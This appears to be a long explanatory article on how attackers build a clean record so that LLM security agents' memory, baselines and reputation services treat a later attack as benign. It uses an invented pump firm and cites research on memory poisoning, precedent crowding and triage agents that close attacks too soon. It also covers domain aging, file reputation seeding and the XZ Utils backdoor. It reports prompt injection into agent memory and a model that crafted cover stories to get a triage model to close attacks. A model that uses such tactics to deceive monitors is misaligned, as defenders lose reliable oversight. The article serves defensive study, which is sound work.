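# Earning a benign history in a security agent's memory before an attack

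## What does a security agent remember, and what is a benign history?

A benign history is a record of harmless behaviour that makes an account, a file, a website or some other part of a computer network look safe. Attackers can build one deliberately by behaving well for weeks or years while the defenders' systems record their activity, then beginning the theft or sabotage only when the record is long enough to lower suspicion. The tactic is older than artificial intelligence, but its targets now include the language-model systems that investigate security alerts and store what they learned from earlier ones.

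Most large organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team of analysts who receive alerts from software that monitors the network. The software sends an alert when it detects something that resembles an attack, such as a login from a new country or a program that almost nobody runs. Many alerts turn out to be harmless. Triage is deciding whether to close an alert as harmless or escalate it to a person. In the documentation for its own triage product, Microsoft describes analysts who spend much of their time filtering out false alarms while real attacks are handled late or missed.

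Security teams hand part of this work to security agents, which are language-model systems that investigate alerts, call tools to gather evidence, and give or propose verdicts. Microsoft's agent starts automatically whenever a supported alert appears. It leaves the incident open for an analyst if its verdict is "malicious" and resolves the alert if its verdict is "false alarm". A wrong "malicious" verdict therefore wastes an analyst's time, while a wrong "false alarm" verdict may mean that nobody looks at the alert again.

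A security agent with no memory of earlier alerts would make many simple mistakes. Dropzone AI, a company that sells a security agent, argues that even a brilliant new analyst will at first do worse than an average colleague with years in the firm, because the colleague can tell that a strange address belongs to a contractor or that odd activity on a server is scheduled maintenance. Vendors give their agents a memory to supply this local knowledge. Attackers have an opportunity because the knowledge is largely a record of activity that has been harmless so far.

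### An invented firm

Orrin Pumps, a fictional company, makes industrial pumps and uses a security agent for triage. Fourteen months ago, somebody registered the domain pumpcatalogue.example and put a genuine catalogue of spare parts on it. Orrin's buyers visit it now and then. An outside contractor has an account for maintaining the machines in Orrin's factory. At about one o'clock every night for the past ten weeks, that account has opened a remote-support tool, a legitimate program that lets a technician control a computer remotely. The account checks the status of a few machines and then closes the tool.

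The same attackers own the domain and have the account's password. One night the session opens as usual, but this time they use the account to gather the firm's design drawings and upload them to the catalogue site. That night is the switch, the moment when an entity with a good record begins to act maliciously. An entity is anything that can have a history: an account, host, domain, file, tool or software publisher. The activity before the switch was a staged history, a benign history that an attacker builds for use in a later attack.

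When the upload raises an alert, Orrin's agent can find the good record in three places. Agent memory is information the agent keeps from past work and retrieves in later investigations. A baseline is a statistical model of an entity's normal behaviour that monitoring software learns from recent activity. Reputation is a trust rating from an outside service that tracks the same entity across many organisations.

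| Store | The catalogue domain | The contractor's account |
|---|---|---|
| Agent memory | An analyst's note from month nine: a parts supplier's site | An analyst's note from week three: the contractor may use the remote-support tool at night |
| Baseline | Occasional visits from the purchasing department | One session at about one o'clock every night |
| Reputation | Fourteen months old, no reports of abuse | None, since no other organisation sees this account |

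The three stores differ in what an attacker must do to fill them. A baseline is built from the activity itself, so seventy quiet nights are enough, even if no analyst ever looks at them. Reputation develops outside the firm, where Orrin can neither watch it form nor correct it. Agent memory is harder to fill because it comes from alerts and the people who handle them. An agent can also consult baselines and reputation services as tools during an investigation, so a team that wiped its agent's memory would still leave good records in the other two stores.

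### How an entry gets into agent memory

The rules for writing to memory vary a good deal between systems, and they decide how much an attacker's good behaviour is worth.

Dropzone AI's *Context Memory*, a guide to the feature of that name, describes three ways to add to the agent's memory. Teams can type in facts by hand or import them in bulk from internal wikis and ticketing systems. The agent can also learn from its own investigations. When an analyst confirms an alert as malicious, or changes the verdict to malicious or benign, the system turns the outcome and the analyst's notes into a new entry.

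There is an asymmetry in that last rule. An analyst who merely agrees that an alert was benign does not trigger it. By this route, then, a staged history enters memory only after a false alarm. The night sessions at Orrin had to look suspicious once. In week three the agent called one of them malicious, an analyst rang the factory manager, the manager confirmed that the contract covers night support, and the analyst changed the verdict and wrote down why. Nobody in that chain was careless. (The false-alarm route may not be the only automatic one. Dropzone AI also lists past investigations that reveal links between users, accounts and devices as a source of memory, without giving the conditions.)

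The guide asks analysts for specific notes, such as "Emily Eaton is approved to run `certutil.exe`" rather than "This is allowed". Certutil is a Windows certificate program that intruders also misuse, so the note will save analysts trouble. But it names only a person and a program, with no period, machine or purpose. If somebody steals Eaton's password next year, the note will also cover the thief. Dropzone AI does describe memory as a source of evidence and not decision logic. Its example is a VPN provider that a firm generally allows, although a particular use of it may still be suspicious. Whether a language model maintains that distinction when a note closely matches the alert would need to be tested.

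The system retrieves stored entries whose meaning is similar to the alert's, so it can find a relevant fact even when the wording differs. It can also retrieve facts that are only loosely related. In an example from the guide, the fact that the engineering team is based in North America influences the analysis of an IT administrator's login from Paris. The company presents this breadth mainly as a strength but concedes that irrelevant facts sometimes surface. In Orrin's case, a note about one contractor's account might influence the analysis of an alert about another's.

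Dropzone AI's *Context Memory* product page puts no limit on the number of entries and advises customers to clear out old ones periodically, so how long an entry lasts depends on how diligently the team does this. The best-practice guide's recommended categories for memory include "trusted domains" and "remote access tooling", which are sensible choices, but Orrin's attackers have prepared both.

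Microsoft requires more steps before an analyst's feedback enters the agent's memory. Its Security Alert Triage Agent began as a tool for phishing emails and now also handles some cloud and identity alerts in preview. When an analyst changes one of the agent's classifications and gives a reason, the system stores the reason for audit only. To have the agent learn from it, the analyst must choose "Use this feedback to teach the agent" and can then preview the "lesson" the agent has made from the feedback. The system checks whether the lesson is relevant to the email and whether it contradicts earlier feedback. The lesson enters memory only when the analyst saves it, and each alert allows one attempt. The agent then uses the lesson as supporting evidence on similar alerts. Administrators can see who submitted each lesson and when, and can reject it.

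According to Microsoft's documentation as of May 2026, this teaching works only for email and collaboration alerts, so the contractor's night sessions could not have produced a lesson. The catalogue domain might have led to one if its owners had sent Orrin's buyers a few harmless newsletters, an employee had reported one of them as phishing, and an analyst had corrected the agent's verdict.

The check for contradictions compares a new lesson with older lessons, not with the state of the world. Suppose that after the switch an analyst tries to teach the agent that mail from the catalogue domain is phishing. The system may report a conflict with the old lesson that such mail is fine. To resolve it, the analyst must reword the new lesson or have the old one rejected, which requires the Security Administrator role. The conflict helps the analyst find the stale entry, but until someone acts on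 it, the older lesson stays in force, and when an attacker has staged the history, the older lesson is always the benign one.

Vobbili's *Giving an AI SOC a Memory* describes a practitioner-built system with no such gate, in which several agents share an index of past cases. The index draws on a log of every agent's verdicts, reasons and evidence, so an agent's own verdict can become a precedent even if nobody has corrected it. A precedent here is a past case and its verdict, retrieved because the case shares a hard indicator with the current alert (a domain, IP address, file hash, software vulnerability, named campaign or known attacker). The system places the earlier verdict and reasoning in the agent's prompt, and the model judges whether they are relevant.

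Matching on hard indicators keeps one contractor's history from being applied to another. It does little against a staged history, because the catalogue domain in month fourteen is the same as the one in month nine. Vobbili also saw a related risk, that a precedent could anchor an agent on a stale verdict, and built the recall feature so that a team can turn it off and run the same historical tickets with and without it.

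The human gate in Microsoft's design probably makes it safer than Vobbili's against forged entries. The gate does much less against Orrin's attackers, because the analyst who checks the note will find that it is correct.

### True records and planted ones

Most published work on attacks against agent memory concerns text that an attacker plants in the store, rather than a history the attacker earns. The text may be a plain assertion. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were hiding prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts told a user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, though the company had done nothing to earn that entry.

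An attacker may also smuggle an instruction into the agent's memory. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a flaw that Cisco's researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer copied a software project, let the agent help, and approved installing a component the project needed. Malicious content then reached the agent's persistent memory and global settings. From there, it could affect the agent's behaviour in unrelated projects and after a restart. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, the most trusted layer of the model's instructions.

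Writing about its office assistant, Microsoft warns that attackers can use memory to "shape behavior gradually over time", which is closer to the staged history. Its example, however, is again a hidden instruction. A shared document contains a concealed command, the assistant does nothing at the time, and an unrelated conversation triggers the command days later.

A planted entry contains a false statement or an order from someone with no right to give it, and Microsoft's classifiers look for such content and remove it before it reaches memory. A staged history contains neither. The catalogue domain is fourteen months old, the contract allows night support, and the seventy sessions took place with nothing going missing. The false part is the inference that the next session will have the same purpose as the last, which is not written explicitly in any store. A filter for false statements will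 therefore pass every entry, and a record of who wrote each one will show that it was an honest analyst.

The distinction is not perfectly clear-cut. Orrin's attackers may well have registered the domain under an invented company name, and they are certainly not the contractor. But these deceptions happened outside the stores, and the log entry showing that the account opened the tool at one o'clock is accurate.

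This difference matters for the two catalogues that security teams use to list threats to AI systems. Both come from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used rankings of software risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists "Memory & Context Poisoning" as entry ASI06. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) explains the mechanism as the injection of "forged or misleading content" that the agent later treats as trusted truth. "Misleading" could stretch to cover a true record that invites a wrong conclusion. OWASP's longer threat catalogue, *Agentic AI* (2025), defines memory poisoning more narrowly, as introducing "malicious or false data", and Orrin's entries were neither when the analysts made them. Yet the same document includes a one-sentence scenario in which an attacker gradually alters the memory of an AI security system until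 it classes malicious activity as normal. This is very close to what happens at Orrin, but the scenario does not specify whether the attacker uses false entries or good conduct.

MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains standard catalogues of attackers' techniques, has one for AI systems called ATLAS. The July 2026 version of *ATLAS* (2026) lists "AI Agent Context Poisoning" as AML.T0080, with memory as the sub-technique AML.T0080.000. insidejob's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an unofficial copy of the entry, lists its tactic as persistence, which means keeping access to a system after gaining it. MITRE describes attackers getting into memory through prompt injection, which is text that a model takes for an instruction, so its description doesn't cover an attacker who injects nothing.

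ATLAS does describe a staged history, but under a different heading. In AML.T0111, "AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation", attackers use developer accounts with genuine past projects, release harmless versions first and gather real downloads, so that their components pass human and automated checks because of their "authentic history and usage patterns". A separate entry, AML.T0109, "AI Supply Chain Rug Pull", covers the malicious update that follows once people have adopted the component. MITRE limits both entries to components used to build AI systems, such as models, datasets and software packages, so neither covers a spare-parts website or a contractor's login. A team that draws its test cases from ASI06 or AML.T0080 will therefore mostly test whether its agent resists injected text, and an agent could pass all of those tests and still close the alert at Orrin.

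## Why does a clean record make a later attack look harmless?

On the night of the switch, Orrin's monitoring software raises an alert because the contractor's account has uploaded an unusually large amount of data to pumpcatalogue.example during a remote-support session. An analyst who knew neither the account nor the site would probably escalate the alert, but Orrin's agent has records of both.

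### From alert to verdict

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for triaging security alerts. One component assigns the alert to a type of investigation, others query logs and user records, and a last one weighs the results and gives a verdict. The designers switched off memory, so nothing carries over from one alert to the next. An agent with memory does the same work, but it also reads from memory before it starts and writes to memory when it finishes.

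At Orrin, the agent first searches its memory for entries that resemble the alert. It finds some earlier sessions and the analyst's note from week three, which allows the contractor to use the tool at night. The system puts these into the model's prompt beside the alert, so the model reads several benign verdicts before it sees any of tonight's evidence.

The agent then chooses what to check. It could list the files the account opened, trace where the connection came from, look for a maintenance request from the factory, or go back to memory. Dropzone AI gives "Is this system expected to generate this activity?" as a typical follow-up question, and Orrin's memory supports answering yes for a session at one o'clock. Nothing in memory covers the upload, but the agent calls the alert a false alarm, and the closed case may become a precedent.

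A clean record can make a later attack look harmless at three points on this path. The model can count the record as evidence for a benign verdict, benign precedents can keep a malicious precedent out of the prompt, and the agent can stop checking sooner than it would without the record. The relevant experiments used refund requests, quiz questions, and alerts without any memory, so applying their results to Orrin takes some inference.

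### The record as evidence

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested how much past decisions sway a model that can also see the written rules. They took 65 refund, warranty and similar requests that were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and showed the models each request alongside three nearly identical past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions on those three cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points, Claude Haiku 5.5's by 28, GPT-6 Luna's by 23 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 11. They detected no shift towards the recorded decisions in three larger models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

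The effect depended on the recorded requests closely resembling the new one. When the records were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, DeepSeek's shift fell to about 6 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Attackers who stage a history naturally produce this resemblance, since they repeat the same session with the same tool at the same hour. Instructions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Telling DeepSeek not to rely on recorded decisions cut it from 39 points to 29, and telling it that those decisions might be wrong cut it to 22.

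The facts of the old cases had the opposite effect. When Yao and colleagues hid the decisions, plainly deserving cases made a doubtful request look worse. For example, a guest's complaint that the hot water runs out after ten minutes looks weak next to one from a guest who had no water at all. This contrast appeared in all six Claude and GPT models, including the three that ignored the recorded decisions. It could help Orrin, because seventy sessions in which nobody touched a drawing ought to make tonight's upload stand out.

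DeepSeek's results for precedents that included both facts and decisions suggest that a defender should worry more about approvals of undeserving cases than of deserving ones. Without precedents, it approved 51.5% of the requests. With three deserving cases marked "approve", which roughly resemble a record of quiet nights, it approved 40%. With three undeserving cases marked "approve", it approved 77%. Orrin's week-three entry partly resembles the undeserving cases because the session looked suspicious and an analyst cleared it, although the analyst described the contract correctly, whereas the approvals in the experiment were wrong under the policy. If the pattern carries over to triage, one corrected false alarm may help the attackers more than all the uneventful nights.

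A run of recent verdicts seems to matter less. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had 12 models judge code, comments and meals after a series of earlier judgments in the same conversation. The earlier judgments moved the next verdict by about five percentage points on average, and roughly twice as much when the model was already unsure. Five earlier judgments had as much effect as fifty, and unfavourable ones had about one and a half times the effect of favourable ones. An agent that works through a night's alerts in one conversation might therefore become slightly more likely to answer "benign", but attackers would gain little by lengthening the run.

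### Forty benign cases and five slots

Suppose that Orrin's agent stores its own verdicts as precedents, as Vobbili's agents do, and that forty of the seventy sessions raised a minor alert that the agent closed. Its memory also holds one malicious case from two years ago, when a thief with another contractor's password used the same remote-support tool to send drawings to an outside website. The agent's prompt has room for five precedents.

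A system that retrieves by meaning gives each of the 41 cases a similarity score and returns the top five. The forty benign cases share the account, the tool, the hour and the machines with tonight's session, while the old theft shares the tool and the upload. Because the forty are nearly identical, they get similar scores, so if one scores higher than the theft, almost all of them do. The model then receives five benign precedents and no malicious one. Picking five cases at random would have included the theft about 12% of the time.

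This outcome is likely but not certain. A system that compared mainly the description of the upload might rank the theft first. One that matched on hard indicators alone would retrieve it only if the two cases shared a domain, an address or a file.

Ordinary document search has the same weakness. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that when a store holds near-identical entries, standard retrieval returns several copies of one passage. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) notes that the extra copies take up space in the prompt and distract the model with repetition instead of giving it complementary evidence. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues asked small models about invented events. Additional copies of a document did not significantly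 improve the answers, but different kinds of documents that supported the same answer improved correctness by 17% to 47%.

When evidence conflicts, extra copies of a claim can change which version a model accepts. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models contradictory facts, one version from a government agency and one from a social-media user. The models generally chose the agency's version. When the user's version appeared twice, all of them switched to it, although the second copy came from the same user and added no information. When the researchers instead attributed a single copy to two users, the models still chose the agency's version. Repeated text evidently had more influence than the number of people behind it, and an instruction to disregard repetition only partly corrected this.

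The forty records of the contractor's sessions similarly look like forty separate observations, but they all depend on one unchecked assumption, that the person using the account is the contractor. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that repetition swayed models less when the prompt already contained evidence for the other side. A malicious precedent in the prompt might therefore have reduced the records' influence, but crowding removes that precedent.

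### Closing the alert too soon

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded network activity and had GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, triage 1,247 alerts. The model had to choose its own log searches. The researchers tried five ways of organising its work, and with each it dismissed at least 40% of the 225 attack alerts.

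Many of these mistakes occurred when the agent's searches returned nothing. Under a method called ReAct, in which each result guides the next search, the agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing and 30.3% when at least one returned a record. An empty result shows only that a particular query found no match. The agent also tended to dismiss alerts on less evidence than it had when it escalated them. Under ReAct, it averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Three of the other four methods showed a similar gap, even though a dismissed alert may get no further review.

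These agents had no memory, so the study does not show that a good record shortens an investigation. But a staged history would easily mislead the kind of agent it describes. A search for earlier malicious activity by the contractor's account will find nothing, because the attackers made sure there was none. The week-three note gives the agent a ready explanation for the session, so further checks seem less necessary, including a review of the opened files that would have exposed the theft.

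Having the agent reconsider its verdicts may add more errors than it fixes. In one method Tsegai and colleagues tested, the model reviewed its own decisions, correcting 16 errors but making 79 correct verdicts wrong. In another, it wrote and answered questions to check its decisions, correcting 25 errors but making 132 correct verdicts wrong.

### The verdict becomes a precedent

Before tonight, Orrin's memory contained no benign case of an upload to the catalogue site. If the agent closes the alert as benign and stores that verdict, the memory will contain one when the next theft happens.

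Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, call the underlying tendency experience-following. The more a stored task resembles the current one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output, including its mistakes. An agent that answered questions about health records got 13% right when it stored everything it had done, and 39% when it stored only correct results. The security example is their weakest evidence, because an agent that classified network attacks improved only from 60% to 63% with the same change.

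Deleting the bad entry may not be enough. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a loop they call error reproduction, in which an agent draws a general rule from old cases, acts on it, and then draws the same rule again from the records of those actions. If an analyst at Orrin deleted the rule "this contractor's uploads are routine", the agent could derive it again from alerts it had closed under that rule. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account, but these do not prove that one caused the other.

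Accuracy figures might not reveal the problem either. Vobbili scores each verdict against whether a human escalated the ticket at the time. If an analyst had also not escalated the upload, the agent's mistake would count as correct.

### What a clean record is worth

Some reassurance is justified, and Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much. In its odds form, the rule is:

**odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio**

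The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the entity is hostile, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the entity is harmless. The figures that follow are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic.

Suppose the prior odds that an account is hostile are 1 to 1,000, and an alert is 1,000 times more likely to come from a hostile account than from a harmless one. Multiplying the two gives a 50% probability that the account is hostile, which any team would escalate.

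The account also has a record of 60 clean days. If a harmless account is always clean, and a careless attacker has a 90% chance of getting through any one day without a visible misstep, the attacker's chance of 60 clean days in a row is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.0018. Multiplying the even odds of hostility by 0.0018 gives a probability of about 0.2%, so the team closes the alert.

The mistake lies in assuming that every attacker is careless. Let *s* be the share of attackers who would stage a history, and assume that they keep it clean. The likelihood ratio of *n* clean days is then:

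**s + (1 − s) × 0.9ⁿ**

If one in ten attackers stages a clean history, the likelihood ratio for 60 clean days is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0018, or about 0.102. The probability of hostility after the alert is then about 9%, roughly fifty times the estimate that assumes no attacker stages a history.

| Clean days before the alert | Every attacker careless | One attacker in ten stages a history |
|---|---|---|
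| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 11% | 17% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| 365 | practically zero | 9.1% |

The second term in the formula shrinks over time but never falls below zero, so the likelihood ratio of a clean record cannot fall below *s*, however long the record. Clean days are informative because they weed out careless attackers, but after 60 days about 98% of the hostile accounts that still have a clean record belong to attackers who staged it. Another ten months of good behaviour would therefore barely lower the ratio.

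If one attacker in ten would stage a benign history, a clean record can justify dividing the odds of hostility by at most ten. An agent makes an error if it lets that record cancel evidence that raises the odds more than tenfold.

The limit still holds under somewhat looser assumptions. If harmless accounts sometimes look bad, a clean record is less typical of them and the ratio goes up. If some attackers try to stage a history and fail, *s* should count only those who succeed. However, the calculation assumes that the alert is equally strong evidence against both kinds of attacker. This favors the defenders, because someone who has spent two months watching Orrin may know how to trigger a weaker alert.

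### Trust makes staging worthwhile

The share *s* depends partly on how defenders treat clean records. To stage a history, attackers must wait weeks before attacking with a working password, and in that time the contractor might change it or an analyst might notice them. The wait helps them only if the record lowers suspicion. Where defenders ignore clean records, few attackers have a reason to build them, so a clean record would be excellent evidence if anyone used it. Once defenders start closing alerts because of good records, more attackers stage them, and a clean record becomes weaker evidence.

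Suppose a team escalates an alert whenever the probability of hostility exceeds 5%. On the figures above, 60 clean days bring the probability below 5% only if fewer than about one attacker in twenty builds a clean history before attacking. While the share is lower than that, the team closes such alerts, and other attackers have reason to copy the tactic. If the share rose above one in twenty, a team that knew this would escalate, and attackers would gain nothing by waiting. The share should therefore settle near one in twenty.

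Real security teams do not know what share of clean records attackers have staged, and it is hard to find out because an attacker whose staged history works is counted as harmless. Attackers can learn more quickly what gets past triage. In a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), an attacking model saw only the triage model's verdicts and could retry with different text in fields it controlled, such as a command line. The texts that worked were cover stories, such as a claim that a team had authorised an urgent fix. Within eight tries, the attacking model got the weaker of two triage models to close 56% of the attack cases that model had previously kept open.

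### The case for using history

Most entities with long clean records are harmless. In the example, an account with 60 clean days and no alert has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hostile, even when a tenth of attackers stage their histories.

Security teams also have little choice but to use some local knowledge. Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed four years of alerts from an American supercomputing centre in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, 115 million in total. About 0.01% were associated with successful attacks, and about 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the detection rule had worked correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The practitioners whom Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed for *99% False Positives* also attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers.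 A better detection rule will not necessarily remove these, because the suspicious activity did happen. Someone has to recognise the legitimate explanation, for example by knowing that a particular contractor works at night.

Canale's simulation gives an idea of how much worse detection would be without such knowledge. One set of detection rules found 69% of the attacks but raised 4,310 false alarms a day. When the system learned which rules routinely fired on which entities and suppressed those combinations, false alarms fell to 62 a day and the rules still found 60% of the attacks. If analysts had time for only ten false alarms a day, the original rules would have found none of the attacks, and the version with exceptions would have found 52%. However, Canale knew that the activity behind the exceptions was benign, whereas at Orrin the attackers supplied some of the activity.

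In the Bayesian example, suppose there are 1,000 hostile accounts and a million harmless ones, and an alert fires on every hostile account and on one harmless account in a thousand. The team receives 2,000 alerts, half of them false. If it closes every alert on an account with 60 clean days, it removes all 1,000 false alarms but misses about 100 attacks. Nearly all of those attacks come from people who were prepared to wait two months and presumably expected to find something worth the wait, so they are not a random tenth of the total.

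## How do attackers get domains, files and software trusted before using them?

Orrin's attackers took a risk every night they used the contractor's account, but the catalogue domain carried almost no risk. They owned it, and nobody at Orrin could inspect it. If a security company had flagged it in month six, they would have lost only a registration fee and a web page. An attacker can keep many such domains at once and use the ones whose records stay clean.

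Files and software can earn trust outside the victim's network in the same way. In the documented cases, the clean period lasted from two hours to more than five years.

### Why an old domain looks safer than a new one

Attackers go through domains quickly because once a security company identifies a phishing site, its customers' filters block the address and the attackers register another. Most malicious domains are therefore very young when they first do harm, and defenders can stop many of them by distrusting new domains. Liu, Li and Xu (2021) report in *Strategically Aged Domain Detection* that their employer, the firewall company Palo Alto Networks, advises customers to block every domain for 32 days after registration.

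A rule like this works against attackers who use a domain soon after registering it, but it no longer applies on day 33. Registering a domain early takes no skill, and an attacker can age fifty as easily as one. Liu and colleagues give two other reasons to register early: older domains can more easily get past some reputation-based detectors, and a stock of spare domains lets attackers resume quickly when a defender blocks the first.

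The researchers, from the company's Unit 42 threat research team, built a detector for domains that sit dormant before attackers use them. It measures each domain's activity by its volume of recorded DNS lookups, the requests that computers make to turn a domain name into a network address. It treats the least active three quarters of domains as dormant and the top 5% as highly active. A domain that jumps from dormant to highly active within a short time counts as "strategically aged", because a legitimate new service usually gains visitors gradually.

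In September 2021, the detector found about 26,000 such domains a day. On the day of the jump, their lookups grew about elevenfold on average. Security products classified 3.8% of them as malicious, compared with 1.27% of newly registered domains. That is roughly a thousand malicious domains a day that a filter on new registrations would have let through.

Their best-known example is the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in a software company's updates to reach its customers. In 2018 the attackers registered the domain they would use to control the malware, and it had little traffic for two years. The main attack traffic began in March 2020, and lookups rose about 165-fold. Two domains behind Pegasus, a spyware program for phones, followed a similar pattern. Their operators registered them in 2019, and the domains received about 15 lookups a day until July 2021, when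 the number suddenly rose 56-fold.

### How much the Unit 42 figures prove

Domains are called "strategically aged" when their traffic jumps after a long idle period, but this pattern doesn't show that anyone planned it. A festival's website could sit idle for months and then get the same jump in traffic when tickets go on sale. About three quarters of the domains the detector found had no bad label.

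The labels are also imprecise, because a domain counted as malicious if just one vendor on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security companies, had flagged it. One false alarm was therefore enough. Another 19% were labeled "suspicious", but that group included parked domains, which show only a placeholder page, and sites with too little content to classify. The count also leaves out any staged domain that nobody has caught yet.

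Liu and colleagues chose the old domains because their traffic had just surged, but they set no such condition for the new registrations. Some of the new domains may have had hardly any visitors, so the sudden traffic, rather than the age, may account for much of the difference between the two groups. The figures do suggest that a defender has no good reason to treat an old domain that suddenly becomes busy as safer than a new one.

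*Detecting Emerging Network Threats From Newly Observed Domains* (2022), a later article by the same Unit 42 team, suggests that attackers rarely wait long before using a domain. The researchers examined domains on the day they first carried any traffic. Those that looked malicious had become active 5.57 days after registration on average, though the detector also caught 152 that had waited more than a year. Fewer than 2% of the malicious-looking domains can have waited that long, because 2% would have been enough to push the average above seven days.

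The detector measured silence, and a staged history can include activity, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that a year-old domain is harmless. Orrin's buyers began visiting pumpcatalogue.example soon after its registration, so by this measure it was active almost at once. The 2021 detector would probably miss it as well, because uploading a set of design drawings moves a lot of data but needs only a few lookups, and the domain would never jump into the top 5%. Both detectors are good at finding domains that attackers left idle, but neither was built to find a spare-parts catalogue with real visitors.

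The figures are also four or five years old, so they are better evidence that attackers age domains than of how many do it today.

### Domains with a previous owner

An attacker can avoid waiting for a new domain to earn a good reputation by taking over one that somebody else has already built up. Domain registrations run for a fixed term, and if the owner stops paying, anyone can eventually register the name. A list of trusted domains records names rather than owners, so the entry will still apply when someone else registers the domain.

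Suppose a real supplier of gaskets to Orrin goes out of business and lets its domain lapse. An attacker who bought the domain would inherit a clean reputation, a record of years of visits from Orrin's purchasing department, and an analyst's note in the agent's memory that correctly described the domain as a supplier's site when it was written. This is not strictly a staged history, because the attacker did none of the good behaviour, but the agent couldn't tell that from the note.

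Unit 42 found that the registration records of many aged domains had changed shortly before the domains became involved in abuse. It also describes a domain that imitated a large American payment network, hosted a phishing campaign in 2020 and expired in 2021. The attacker registered it again in March 2022, and the detector recorded traffic to it starting that September. This is only a partial example because the domain had already been used for phishing, but it shows an attacker returning to an expired domain and then leaving it idle for nearly six months.

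Defenders can check whether a domain has changed owners, but this is not always easy. When a domain lapses completely and someone registers it again, its registration date resets, so an agent can notice that the date is later than the note in its memory that lists the domain as benign. If a buyer takes over the domain before it lapses, the old date stays. The agent would then have to look for other changes, such as a new registrar or new name servers, but many honest companies change those too.

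### Files that a rating service has already seen

Files can build up a reputation much faster than domains. Two Windows features rely on file reputation. SmartScreen, part of the system since Windows 8, checks programs from the internet when a user opens them. Smart App Control, introduced with Windows 11, checks each program with a Microsoft cloud service as it starts. Programs known to be safe can run, while unknown programs run only if they have a valid digital signature, a cryptographic stamp that ties a program to its publisher.

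Elastic's *Dismantling Smart App Control* (2024) describes several weaknesses in these features, including reputation seeding, which gives a file a staged history. An attacker introduces their own harmless-looking program, lets the service rate it, and uses it later. The program might contain a flaw known to the attacker, or code that stays inactive until a certain date. In Elastic's test, Smart App Control gave the sample a good label about two hours after it had run on one machine. SmartScreen appeared to require evidence of much wider use before trusting a program.

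Two hours on one computer is barely a history, so an attacker who can get a good label that quickly doesn't need to be patient. However, the timing comes from a single sample, and Elastic, which reported it, sells a competing reputation service. Microsoft runs the ratings in its own cloud and can change them without outsiders noticing, so the two-hour figure applies to the service as it was in 2024. Elastic also seeded the sample itself. Dark Reading's *Attackers Use Multiple Techniques to Bypass Reputation-Based Security* reported that Elastic had found attackers using the technique, but Elastic's own article describes only its test.

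Seeding is a problem for an agent that retrieves precedents by file hash, a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If the harmful code was in the program from the start, the file and its hash stay the same when the attack begins, so the agent correctly retrieves its earlier verdict that this exact file is benign. A software update changes the hash, so a search by hash finds no precedent. But a search by product name or publisher will find all the good verdicts on earlier versions, and the agent may apply them to code that nobody has rated.

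Elastic recommends that security teams also look at local reputation, meaning how common a file is within their own organisation. A downloaded program that has run on only one of a firm's computers deserves a closer look, whatever its rating elsewhere. This would help against a seeded file that an attacker sends to one person at Orrin, but not when the attacker has persuaded many people to install the software.

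### XZ Utils: two years of useful work

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. A volunteer named Lasse Collin maintained it mostly alone for years. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how someone using the name Jia Tan became his co-maintainer and then added a backdoor, a hidden way into computers running the software.

Tan sent a first small patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021. Others followed, and Collin accepted the first of them in February 2022. Between April and June, two other correspondents complained on the list about Collin's slow progress and pressed him to hand the project over. Neither seems to have appeared anywhere else on the internet. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. On 29 June he wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

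By 30 December 2022, Tan could add changes to the project without Collin's involvement, and in March 2023 Tan published a release. In January 2024, Tan moved the project's website to a page Tan controlled. Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024, hidden in files that looked like test data, and published version 5.6.0 the next day. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) instead dates the first backdoor commit to 22 January. On several major Linux systems, the service that handles remote logins indirectly loads part of XZ Utils, so the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on those machines without logging in.

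Tan's record was large, and nearly all of it was honest work. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) puts Tan's output at over 500 patches across several projects. Przymus and Durieux classified Tan's changes to XZ Utils line by line and found more documentation and translation than program code. Tan also reviewed other people's code competently, answered users' questions and announced releases. Only eight commits, or recorded changes, were malicious. Anyone who had checked one of Tan's earlier contributions would very probably have found nothing wrong.

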